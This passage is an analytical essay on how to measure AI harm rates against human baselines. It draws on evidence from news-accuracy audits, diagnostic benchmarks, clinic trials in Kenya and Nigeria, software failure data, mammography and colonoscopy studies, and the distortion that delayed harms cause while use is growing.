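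Both companies draw a sample of views and have reviewers judge the content. This avoids the main weakness of incident databases, because a post can enter the sample without anyone complaining about it. It also partly addresses the problem of non-users, because it counts people who see a fake video even if they have never used the tool that made it. An AI company could sample chatbot replies in the same way, but human reviewers would then be reading private conversations.

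These rates count exposure to prohibited content, so prevalence can fall when a company relaxes its rules, even if people see the same posts. The numerator excludes content that is misleading but permitted, which probably includes much of what worries people about diffuse harm. The rates also count a view of a false claim the same way whether the viewer believes it or laughs at it.

An average over views also does not show who sees the content. Suppose a million people each see 100 posts, and 0.1% of the views break the rules. Those 100,000 views could be one each for 100,000 people or 100 each for 1,000 people, and the second case is likely to be much worse for those people. Publishing the distribution across users would solve that problem, but it would not supply an unexposed group or measure what the content did to anyone's beliefs. The platforms' figures therefore answer the objection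 that informational harm offers nothing to count, but not the objection about causation.

### News accuracy, where people make errors too

News is a more promising case, because researchers have measured errors by both AI and people. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC published *News Integrity in AI Assistants*. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers, with significant sourcing problems in 31% and significant accuracy problems in 20%. Including minor problems, the figure was 81%.

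Newspaper errors are the obvious human comparison. In a 2005 study, the American journalism researcher Scott Maier surveyed about 4,800 people who had been sources for stories in 14 American newspapers. They found errors in 61% of local news and feature stories. In later work, Maier found that newspapers corrected fewer than 2% of the stories with factual errors. A count based on published corrections would therefore miss most newspaper errors.

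Dividing the AI figures by Maier's 61% gives a rate ratio of 1.3 for all faults, 0.74 for significant problems only, and 0.33 for major accuracy problems. The assistants look worse than newspapers on the first ratio and better on the other two. None of these comparisons is fair. Maier's figure includes small factual slips and complaints about emphasis, so it is not comparable to major accuracy problems alone. The broadcasters' total includes poor sourcing, which Maier's sources were not asked to look for in the same way.

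The judges also differed. A person quoted in a story knows whether the newspaper got their job title right, but may know little about the rest of the story. The broadcasters' journalists checked whole answers, and they had an interest in the result because AI assistants compete with their employers for readers. Writing a local feature from interviews is also a different task from writing a short answer about world events from other people's articles. Maier's newspapers are two decades older than the assistants, which date from 2025 and have since improved.

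Still, the obstacles are practical. Answers can be counted, most of their facts can be checked, and people do similar work. Reporters could answer the same questions from the same material, and graders could mark all the answers without knowing which came from AI. This would give a human baseline for errors in the news, but it would not show how many readers believed those errors or what they did as a result.

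## The view that AI should be compared with people on the same task

A test that gives reporters and AI assistants the same questions needs no count of how often people use AI. The third view extends this design to any work that both AI systems and people do. With n cases each, the exposure cancels out:

rate ratio = (AI errors / n) / (human errors / n) = AI errors / human errors

A controlled comparison does not require companies to open their logs or regulators to keep a register of AI use. People may turn to AI for their hardest cases, a problem that usage data leave unsolved. The comparison deals with this by giving AI and people the same cases or assigning cases at random.

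The result applies only to cases like those in the test, and it cannot show whether total harm is rising. But a clinic manager can use the ratio alone to choose between an AI system and a member of staff, provided that the test resembles the clinic's work.

### The double-standard argument

Supporters of direct comparison add that nobody measures most human work either. American death certificates do not list medical error as a cause of death, so researchers extrapolate from samples of patient records. Makary and Daniel, in *Medical error—the third leading cause of death in the US* (2016), estimated about 251,000 deaths from error a year. Rodwin and colleagues, in *Rate of Preventable Mortality in Hospitalized Patients* (2020), estimated about 22,000 preventable deaths. The estimates differ by a factor of eleven, even though medicine studies its mistakes more closely than most professions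 do.

On this argument, a regulator applies a double standard by demanding a full denominator from AI developers and none from the people now doing the work. The demand harms people if the human practice it protects is worse than the AI, even though it looks cautious. Nidhi Kalra of RAND and David Groves made this case for driverless cars in *The Enemy of Good* (2017). In a related paper, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), Zerilli and colleagues argue that critics expect better explanations from algorithms than from human decision-makers.

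Asking for AI error rates while leaving human error rates unmeasured is inconsistent, but this gives no reason to think that an AI system does better, because the human rate could be low as well as high. There are also reasons to ask more of a new system. Licensing, supervision and malpractice suits restrain human error to some degree even where nobody measures it, and a hospital that replaces its staff with AI may struggle to reverse the decision. The argument for comparing AI with people works best against demands that no developer could meet, such as a count of every use of a model, when a trial on a few thousand cases would show whether the system does better than people on the same task.

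### Microsoft's test of diagnosis

In October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a comparison of this kind in *Science*. They tested doctors against the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in which one language model plays a panel of five doctors. One ranks the possible diagnoses, another argues against the leading one, and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little.

*SDBench*, by Nori, Daswani and colleagues, turns case reports into simulated consultations. The doctor or AI system starts with a short summary that does not reveal the diagnosis, then asks questions and orders tests before giving a final diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case report and releases only what the doctor or system asks for. If the report lacks a test result, the gatekeeper invents a realistic one, because a missing result would suggest that the test was irrelevant.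 Another model, the judge, scores the final diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

MAI-DxO was right in 83% of 304 complex cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians were right in 36% with textbooks and online references and in 22% without them. On more typical emergency cases the scores were 80% and 47%. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) describes the system as more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Wrong diagnoses are closer to a harm rate, and the gap looks larger when they are the unit:

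| Cases | Physicians wrong | MAI-DxO wrong | Rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complex, physicians without references | 78% | 17% | 0.22 |
| Complex, physicians with references | 64% | 17% | 0.27 |
| Typical emergency cases | 53% | 20% | 0.38 |

Chance is unlikely to explain differences this big. In an earlier version of the study, Nori, Daswani and colleagues' *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), 21 American and British generalists made 764 diagnoses, but on only 56 different cases. A score of 80% on 56 cases is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, much less than the gap of about 60 points between the system and the doctors.

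The choice of baseline is more open to dispute. In the earlier version, the researchers barred physicians from using outside sources because the original cases and their answers are online. The *Science* version shows that references cut the physicians' errors on complex cases from 78% to 64%. Generalists can also refer baffling patients to specialists, but the study had no specialist teams. Nori and colleagues ask whether an AI system with a specialist's knowledge of every field should be compared with one doctor or with a whole hospital. The published baseline is about right if the alternative is a lone generalist in a remote clinic, but it is probably too low for a patient in a large teaching hospital.

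Case mix is a bigger problem. The journal cases in the earlier version included no patients who were healthy or had a harmless condition, so the researchers could not measure false positives. In a hypothetical clinic, 20 of every 1,000 patients have a serious disease. The doctor finds 70% of them and wrongly suspects the disease in 5% of the others. The AI system finds 90% and wrongly suspects it in 15%. On a test of only sick patients, the AI system scores 90% and the doctor 70%. In the clinic, the AI system finds 18 sick people instead of 14, but it also wrongly suspects the disease in 147 healthy people, compared with 49 for the doctor. Whether that is better depends on the disease and on what the follow-up tests do to people.

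AI systems may well order more of those tests. In *Care recommendations by large language models were associated with higher healthcare costs*, Xi (2026) reports that across 200 cases, the tests and referrals language models recommended cost 3.2 times as much as those physicians recommended. But the excess testing seems avoidable. In the 2025 version of Microsoft's study, testing cost $7,850 per case when OpenAI's o3 model worked on its own, compared with $2,963 for the physicians. With the panel of five and a budget, the same model cost about $2,400 per case and was slightly more accurate than on its own.

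The other limit is that the consultations were simulated in text. Nobody treated a patient, and the scores don't measure whether anyone would have recovered sooner. Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently.

Another *Science* study, by Brodeur and colleagues, had already used 76 real emergency cases. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's o1 model outperformed physicians on these and on several other reasoning tasks. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, praised the paper but objected to its press release's claim that AI had beaten doctors at emergency room decisions. In the Science Media Centre's *expert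 reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Carneiro points out that the task was to suggest possible diagnoses as a second opinion. Neither the model nor the physicians had to make decisions in real time or manage a patient.

### Clinics in Kenya and Nigeria

Three studies have put language models into working clinics, where the models advise health workers instead of replacing them. The largest, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), was a collaboration between OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Most of Penda's clinicians are clinical officers, who train for three years and then do a year's internship. The tool, AI Consult, checks the electronic record as the clinician types. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice that the clinician may ignore, and red for a safety problem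 that the clinician must acknowledge before going on. Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians, and the study covered 39,849 visits. Independent physicians then checked the notes from a sample of visits for errors.

The study also supplies a human baseline of the sort that is usually missing. Korom and colleagues report 16% fewer diagnostic errors with the tool, and that one visit in every 18.1 avoided such an error. That second figure is an absolute reduction of 5.5 percentage points, so the baseline follows:

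diagnostic errors without AI = 5.5% / 0.16 ≈ 35% of visits

treatment errors without AI = 7.2% / 0.13 ≈ 55% of visits

If the reviewers were right, unaided clinicians made a treatment error in more than half of their visits. This is good evidence for one part of the double-standard argument, since this high human error rate was discovered only because somebody was testing an AI system.

But patients did not clearly benefit. When Penda phoned them afterwards, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. A later trial at Penda, reported by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, was designed mainly to measure patient outcomes. It randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients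 between April and July 2025. Experts judged whether each patient's treatment had failed within 14 days. That is a short period, although few AI trials follow patients for years as a Swedish trial of breast-cancer screening did.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinician, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI. Differences in case mix probably explain the reversal. One clinic, Zimmerman, supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's. The estimates favoured AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. Still, the interval for the adjusted odds ratio runs from 0.55 to 1.08, so the trial did not establish a benefit. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool was safe and that any benefit is probably modest.

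The third study, *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026), explains why reviewers and patients might disagree. It took place in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. A health worker saw each patient, wrote a care plan, received comments from a language model and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both versions of the plan without knowing which was which. Three academic doctors judged a sample of the plans from the written notes alone. The study included 660 visits, but the physicians' ratings cover only the last 491 because a software error in the early weeks had always put the unassisted plan first.

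| Study | Judged from written notes | Judged closer to the patient |
|---|---|---|
| Korom and colleagues | 16% fewer diagnostic errors, 13% fewer treatment errors | No significant difference in how patients felt |
| Agweyu and colleagues | Odds of an appropriate treatment plan 1.7 times as high | No significant difference in treatment failure |
| Abaluck and colleagues | Academic doctors preferred the assisted plans | Physicians who saw the same patients found little or no improvement |

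Laboratory results in Nigeria were also mixed. The model's advice led to fewer negative malaria tests but more negative tests for anaemia and urinary infections. It did not significantly increase the number of infections or anaemia cases found.

The pattern in the table may arise because language models improve the notes. A reviewer who has only the notes cannot see what the health worker failed to ask or left out, so a fuller and more consistent note looks like better care. Automated grading may overstate the improvement further. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 grade the visits, its grades showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians' grades.

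The other explanation is that most errors in primary care do little lasting damage. Treatment failed within two weeks for about 2% of Penda's patients, while reviewers in the earlier study found treatment errors in about 55% of unassisted visits. Even if errors caused every failure, fewer than one error in 25 would have caused a failure. Both explanations may be true, and under either one an error rate is only a proxy for a harm rate, even in a study that gives both sides the same patients.

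### People working with AI

The Microsoft study compares AI with doctors, whereas the African studies compare health workers who have AI with health workers who don't. These comparisons can give very different results for the same model. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024) made both comparisons in a trial of 50 physicians using written cases. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional references scored 74%. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional references.

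So access to a better diagnostician barely helped, and the Penda trial suggests one reason. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the tool's red alerts and rated about 92% of them safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 20% of cases and partly in 57%. The panel judged the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice unjustified in 72% of cases.

Clinicians who trust the advice more would not necessarily do better, and their satisfaction with it evidently does not show whether they can tell good advice from bad. In Nigeria the model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, which were about as likely to move the plan away from the physician's tests and prescriptions as towards them. Health workers followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking the useful ones, yet they found the feedback very helpful. So did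 all the surveyed clinicians who used the tool in the first Penda study.

These results come from older, weaker models, and better advice would need less filtering. But a hospital that buys an AI system because it beat doctors in a test, and then has doctors supervise it, is still using an arrangement that the test did not cover.

### Failures per code change

Companies rarely give the same software task to an AI system and a person, which makes the two hard to compare directly. Software should otherwise suit such comparisons, because companies already log every change to their code. Engineers also have a standard measure, the change failure rate, which is the share of deployments that cause a fault serious enough to need reversing or urgently fixing.

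Most published figures instead compare time periods or collections of existing code. Cortex, which makes tools for engineering teams, reported in its 2026 benchmark, *Engineering in the Age of AI*, that incidents per pull request (a proposed change to a program) had risen by 23.5% in a year. Pull requests per author rose by 20%, so incidents per author rose by about 48%. These figures cover all changes, whether people or AI wrote them. The increase is consistent with AI writing worse code, but equally consistent with people reviewing more changes in less time.

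CodeRabbit, which sells an AI code reviewer, did separate AI-assisted code from human code in its *State of AI vs Human Code Generation Report* (2025). Its tool flagged an average of 10.8 issues per pull request across 320 that AI had helped write and 6.5 across 150 that appeared to be human work, a ratio of 1.7. But programmers may use AI for different jobs from those they do by hand, and some of the apparently human code could have come from AI. A flagged issue also need not cause a failure in use. Both reports describe the tools of 2025, so neither is a good guide to current models.

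Random assignment would solve most of this, and it is feasible. In 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial that randomly assigned 246 real programming tasks to either allow or forbid AI use. The trial measured how long tasks took. Measuring failures would require many more tasks. If 5% of code changes made without AI fail, a trial would need about 6,700 changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 4% with AI. A large software company makes that many changes in a short time.

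Even this trial's results would depend on more than who wrote the code, because teams test and review changes before releasing them. If a team checks AI code twice as carefully as human code, the AI code could start with twice as many bugs and still cause the same number of failures after release. The human baseline is also disappearing at companies where AI writes nearly everything, because the few changes people still write by hand are unlikely to be typical.

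### Claims with no human baseline

Public claims that AI makes fewer mistakes than people often aren't based on a comparison of the two on the same task. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI models probably hallucinate (state something invented as fact) less than humans, though in more surprising ways. He added that it depends on how one measures it. For example, suppose a person and a model each get 100 questions and may decline to answer. The person answers 40 and gets 6 wrong, while the model answers 95 and gets 12 wrong. The model has the lower error rate per answer given (about 13% against 15%) but the higher rate per question asked (12% against 6%).

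| | Wrong per question asked | Wrong per answer given |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 6% | 15% |
| AI model | 12% | 12.6% |

The model hallucinates twice as often per question and slightly less often per answer. Somebody who relies on whatever comes back should probably care about the per-question rate, because a refusal prompts them to look elsewhere and a false answer doesn't. Amodei cited no measurement of either rate. The remark about surprising errors also weakens the reassurance, since people are less likely to check for mistakes they don't expect.

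The opposite claim, that AI is flooding the courts with falsehoods, often relies on a database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris. It lists court decisions about filings that contained AI-invented material, typically citations of cases that don't exist, and had passed 500 entries by the end of 2025. Charlotin says it does not track all false citations or all use of AI in court. Like other incident databases, it misses errors that nobody notices and has no denominator, which here would be the total number of AI-assisted filings. A thousand bad filings would be 1% of 100,000 AI-assisted filings but 0.01% of ten million.

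The human baseline depends on which errors are counted. Lawyers almost never invented whole cases before chatbots, so on that error alone AI would look far worse than people at almost any error rate. But lawyers have always misquoted judgments and cited cases that no longer stand, and no court systematically counts those errors. Many of the people in the database had no lawyer. Without AI, they might have cited the wrong cases, or lost because they cited nothing.

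This gap would be fairly easy to close, because anyone with access to a law library can check a citation. Researchers could draw random filings from 2019 and 2026, check every citation, and compare the share that are false or misleading in each year. Even without knowing who had used AI, they would learn whether filings as a whole had become less reliable, which matters more to a judge than which tool produced the error.

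### Accuracy on one try and on every try

Testing an AI system once on each case measures its average accuracy, which can hide how unreliable it is. Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google tested 18 models on *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average for those five fell to 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

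Two systems with the same average error rate can differ greatly in consistency. A system that always fails on the same 3% of questions will answer the other 97% correctly every time, while one that fails at random 3% of the time will answer only about 86% of questions correctly five times in a row (0.97⁵). Users can learn to avoid the first system's weak spots, but the second could fail on a task it has repeatedly done well. People are inconsistent too, so a fair comparison would also give them repeats and variants of each task, preferably at both the start and end of a shift.

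Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that some model had already got wrong, so its error rates do not describe ordinary use. It is better evidence of the kinds of errors models make. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. In Microsoft's diagnostic test, the gatekeeper described findings in words, so neither the doctors nor the AI system had to read a scan. An AI system could do very well on that test and still be weak at visual perception.

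### Fewer errors but more harm

Counting errors treats them all as equal, and people and AI systems may not make the same kinds of mistake. Suppose a person errs on 5% of tasks and each error does 1 unit of harm, while an AI system errs on 2% of tasks and each error does 4 units. The expected harm per task is then:

person: 0.05 × 1 = 0.05

AI system: 0.02 × 4 = 0.08

The AI system makes 60% fewer errors than the person but does 60% more harm. It is safer only if its average error does less than 2.5 times (0.05 / 0.02) as much harm as the person's.

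Researchers often collect information about severity and then discard it. The judge in Microsoft's test uses a five-point scale on which a 3 means the right general kind of disease with a major mistake, and a 1 means a diagnosis that would probably lead to harmful care. The headline accuracy counts both as wrong. Publishing the number of diagnoses at each score, for physicians and for the AI system, would show whether their errors were equally bad.

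An average of 4 units of harm per error may also come mostly from a few disasters. The AI system's 200 errors over 10,000 tasks do 800 units of harm in total, but 199 of them could do 1 unit each and the other 601. A trial of 1,000 tasks would miss an error that severe about 90% of the time. The researchers would then see about 20 minor errors from the AI system and 50 from the person, and they would reasonably but wrongly conclude that the AI system does 60% less harm.

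If an error occurs once in 10,000 tasks, the rule of three implies that it would take about 30,000 tasks to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Outcomes that are uncommon but less rare also need large trials. With treatment failure at 2%, the Penda trial would have needed roughly 11,000 patients in each group, more than twice as many as it had, for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 1.5%. The actual requirement is higher, because that figure doesn't account for the tendency of patients of the same clinician to have similar results.

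## Delayed harms, and why current rates understate them

People usually learn of a crash at once, and they know which trip it happened on. A missed cancer may come to light two years after the scan, and a security flaw may sit in a program until somebody exploits it. A doctor who loses a skill through relying on AI may never notice. The three views of AI harm differ on whether anyone can trace such late harm to the use that caused it. People who favor building rates from usage data assume that good records make this possible, while those who oppose rates for diffuse harm assume that by the time the harm appears, it has too many possible causes. Researchers who compare AI with people on the same task could follow both groups for years, but most diagnostic comparisons end once the diagnosis is scored.

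### How growth hides late harm

Even if investigators eventually trace every late harm, a rate calculated today will be too low while use is growing. Suppose that each use causes r harms on average, that every harm appears L years after the use, and that use multiplies by g each year. This year's harms then come from a year in which use was smaller by a factor of gᴸ:

harms this year = r × use this year / gᴸ

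apparent rate = harms this year / use this year = r / gᴸ

The usage index that Trout and colleagues compiled for frontier AI rose 19.26-fold from 2023 to 2025, so g, the annual growth factor, is about 4.4 (the square root of 19.26). With a one-year lag, the apparent rate is 23% of the true one. One part of the index, business spending on access to models, grew 25-fold, or fivefold a year. At that growth rate, the same lag would make the apparent rate 20% of the true one. Single-purpose AI, such as software that reads scans, may spread much more slowly.

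| Lag | Use stable | Use doubles each year | Use grows 4.4-fold each year | Use falls by a fifth each year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 100% | 71% | 48% | 112% |
| 1 year | 100% | 50% | 23% | 125% |
| 2 years | 100% | 25% | 5% | 156% |

The percentages give the apparent rate as a share of the true rate. Waymo's driving grew about as fast as AI use, so its record shows how much a delay could matter. If every crash in the IIHS study had taken a year to surface, an analyst at the end of 2024 would have divided the 16 crashes of 2023 by the 40 million miles of 2024 and reported 0.4 crashes per million miles instead of 1.18.

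The volume of most human work changes little from year to year, so the human rate isn't understated in this way. At 4.4-fold growth and a one-year lag, an AI system that did four times as much harm per use as people would appear slightly safer than people (4 / 4.4 = 0.91). If AI is also taking work away from people, the human rate is overstated, because late harms from last year's larger volume of human work are divided by this year's smaller volume, as in the last column of the table.

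Some harms appear at once, so a calculation that uses only the average lag can overstate the bias. If half appear in the year of use, 30% a year later and 20% after two years, the apparent rate is 58% of the true one. AI systems may also be getting safer, which would reduce the bias. If harm per use halves every year, this year's late harms come from systems twice as dangerous as today's, and the apparent rate is 46% of the current rate instead of 23%. Harm per use would have to fall 4.4-fold a year to cancel the bias.

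While use grows at a steady rate, the apparent rate of a delayed harm is too low by the same factor every year, so its trend is accurate even though its level is not. A real fall of 10% still shows up as 10%. If growth slows from 4.4-fold to twofold a year, the apparent rate of a harm with a one-year lag rises from 23% to 50% of the true rate, more than doubling although the systems have not changed. No product can multiply its use by 4.4 every year for long, so some apparent rates of delayed harm will probably rise in this way, and critics may read the rise as a decline in safety.

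### Cancers that appear between screenings

One remedy is to divide late harms by the use that produced them. The Swedish MASAI trial of breast-cancer screening did this and also had a comparison group. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard. In the other group, an AI system called Transpara scored each examination for risk, which determined whether one or two radiologists would read it, and marked suspicious areas for them.

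The early results favoured AI. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) recounts that screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and that radiologists using AI had 44% less to read. But those detection rates covered only the cancers that screening caught. A cancer that both the radiologist and the AI system missed would surface later, when the woman found a lump or fell ill.

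Such cases are called interval cancers, and the trial counted those diagnosed before the next screening or within two years of a woman's last one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had decided that AI would count as non-inferior if its rate was no more than 20% higher, and the top of the confidence interval is just within that limit.

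The MASAI trial gives good evidence that AI did not miss many more cancers, but much weaker evidence that it missed fewer. A trial would need roughly 590,000 women in each group, about eleven times as many as MASAI had, to have an 80% chance of confirming a fall from 1.76 to 1.55.

AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared afterwards. Some of the other extra cancers would presumably have been found at a later screening, in which case those women started treatment earlier because of AI. Others might never have caused any trouble, in which case the treatment harmed those women. Two years of follow-up cannot show how many cancers were of each kind, and Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

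The lag cannot bias this comparison, because both groups had the same number of women, enrolled over the same months and followed for the same time. The final results appeared in January 2026, nearly five years after the first woman joined.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

Lost skill is harder to count than missed cancer because it can harm patients examined without AI. A rate of harm per AI-assisted examination would exclude those patients.

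The best-known evidence comes from Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centres installed AI that highlights possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it only on some days. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after installation. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5. The 19 doctors had an average of more than 27 years' experience.

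If AI caused the fall, the fall also distorts same-task comparisons. Once the centres had AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with it and 22.4% without it. A trial run in those months would have shown a gain of about 3 points from AI, although the doctors had been finding adenomas more often before it arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this may explain part of the benefit in earlier randomised trials. Using AI may already have changed how the doctors in such trials perform without it.

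There are good reasons to doubt that AI caused the whole fall. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, points out that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, so the doctors may have been rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

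Budzyń and colleagues attribute the extra work to Poland's suspension of its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The two groups of patients may therefore have differed in ways the records do not show, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex.

The study's breakdowns give further grounds for caution. Five of the 19 doctors account for about two-thirds of the missing detections, and the centre with the highest detection rate beforehand had the largest drop, as one would expect if its earlier rate had been partly luck. Doctors found almost the same average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, in both periods (0.062 and 0.063 per examination). If the doctors were missing more growths, these were probably the less dangerous ones, though advanced adenomas are too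 rare for a sample of this size to confirm this.

In a letter published under the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) prefer to call the effect skill reallocation. Doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably, and may give more attention to something else, such as inspecting the whole bowel lining. They argue that this becomes unsafe only when institutions fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong, and they recommend regular practice with the AI switched off. In a reply printed with the letter, the study's leaders say they meant to generate hypotheses, and they call for rigorous trials to test whether the effect is real.

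A later Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. The odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12, which excludes a drop as large as the Polish one (0.69). The seven less experienced doctors did better with AI, but after adjustment for differences between the doctors, they returned to about their starting level once they stopped using it.

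The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any effect may fade once the AI is gone. The Norwegian trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 mm, and the Polish doctors could have been missing more of those. The Polish situation is more relevant to a hospital that uses AI every day, because doctors there would face an outage while still used to having help.

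Detection rates are an early substitute for the harm that matters, which is cancer years later. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), from the team behind another study that found no loss of skill, agrees that nobody yet knows whether AI-supported detection prevents cancers after colonoscopy, and that finding out will take much longer follow-up. As of the 2026 review *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, no randomised trial had shown a reduction in bowel cancer or deaths from it. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) looks for an answer from large continuing studies such as ACCEPT, the project that produced the Polish data.

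### When the model changes before the results arrive

The results of a five-year trial may describe a product that hospitals no longer buy. MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, 13 months before the trial's final results.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared the model before and after the update on 117,709 Norwegian mammograms from 2009 to 2018, when it was already known which women had developed cancer. The newer version gave the top risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the share was almost unchanged, at 44.5% against 45.0%.

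Many individual scores changed despite that stability. Of the 200 interval cancers, 23 rose to the top score with the new version and 24 fell from it. Of the 737 cancers found at screening, 58 rose and 11 fell. In MASAI, two radiologists read each examination with the top score and one read each of the others, so under the same rule those 11 women would have lost their second reader. The newer version also gave the top score to more of the examinations that had led to false alarms. It is probably better overall, but Larsen and colleagues say its net benefit in practice remains unknown.

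Testing each new version on an archive of old cases with known outcomes is still the best way to deal with rapid turnover. It takes weeks, and researchers don't have to wait for new cancers. The method works because a mammogram is the same whichever version reads it. It would work much less well for a chatbot, because each reply changes what the user writes next, and an old transcript can't show how that person would have responded to a different model.

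Language models also change much faster than screening software. *When Technology Outruns Science* (2026) examined 1,845 publications that compared language models and found that the median model was 531 days old when a 2026 study appeared. More than two-thirds of that year's studies tested models at least a year old. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) measured the time since the release of the newest model family a study names, and found an average of about a year and a half by mid-2026. If a typical study added two years of follow-up, its results would describe a model about three and a half years old.

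Such results could still show how much harm past use had done, which matters to the people harmed and to a court. They would also be useful because faulty code stays in service after the model that wrote it is retired. But they cannot give a reliable rate for the current model. The old rate is not necessarily even an upper limit. Models generally improve, but the 11 cancers that lost their top score show that an update can be better on average and worse for particular people.

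Many papers do not record what a later researcher would need to follow up on them. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras, 2026) reviewed 18,574 papers that evaluate language models and found that only 18.4% of those available in full text give the date of testing. About a fifth of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclose whether reasoning was switched on. If a model name covers several versions and the date is missing, nobody can later work out which version produced the results.

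### Records that could tie late harm to its cause

To settle the disagreement, analysts would need cohorts defined by date and model version. Each cohort would include everyone on whom a given version was used in a given month, and its size would stay fixed while the harms accumulated. Suppose a system handled 100,000 cases in 2024 and 440,000 in 2025, and that 100 harms from the 2024 cases came to light in 2025. Dividing those harms by the 2025 cases gives 0.23 per 1,000, but dividing them by the 2024 cases they came from gives 1 per 1,000. Analysts could then compare versions over the same length of time after use, for example by counting the harms that appeared within 12 months.

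Insurers have long used a similar method to estimate claims that have not yet arrived. If 40% of all claims from past cohorts came in during the first year, they multiply a new cohort's first-year claims by 2.5. This assumes that harms from a new version surface at the same pace as those from older versions, which is doubtful for AI. Trout and colleagues expect models built on past claims to lag behind the technology, because the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete alone is doubling roughly every four months.

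The second requirement is to link each use to what happened afterwards. Larsen and colleagues could do so because Norway's screening programme records both the examination and any later cancer. Software teams are well placed too, since their version-control systems already show when each line of code changed and who changed it. If they also recorded which model wrote the line, they could trace a flaw discovered in 2028 to its source. Chatbots are the hardest case, because linking conversations to medical records would require users' consent, and those who agreed might differ from those who refused.

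Some harm, such as the dependency on chatbots that Jiao and colleagues describe, builds up over many uses, so there is no single date from which to measure a lag. For this kind of harm, a cohort should be people who started using a product in the same month. Researchers would track their sleep, schoolwork or friendships, and would not need to identify a single reply that caused the harm.

But they would need a comparison group, and they should choose it before seeing any results. Otherwise a company or its critics could pick whichever baseline made the product look best or worst. Random assignment is the strongest option. A hospital group that cannot install AI everywhere at once could randomly choose the order in which its clinics get it, and use the later clinics as the comparison. For a harm that takes two years to appear, the last clinics would have to wait at least that long.

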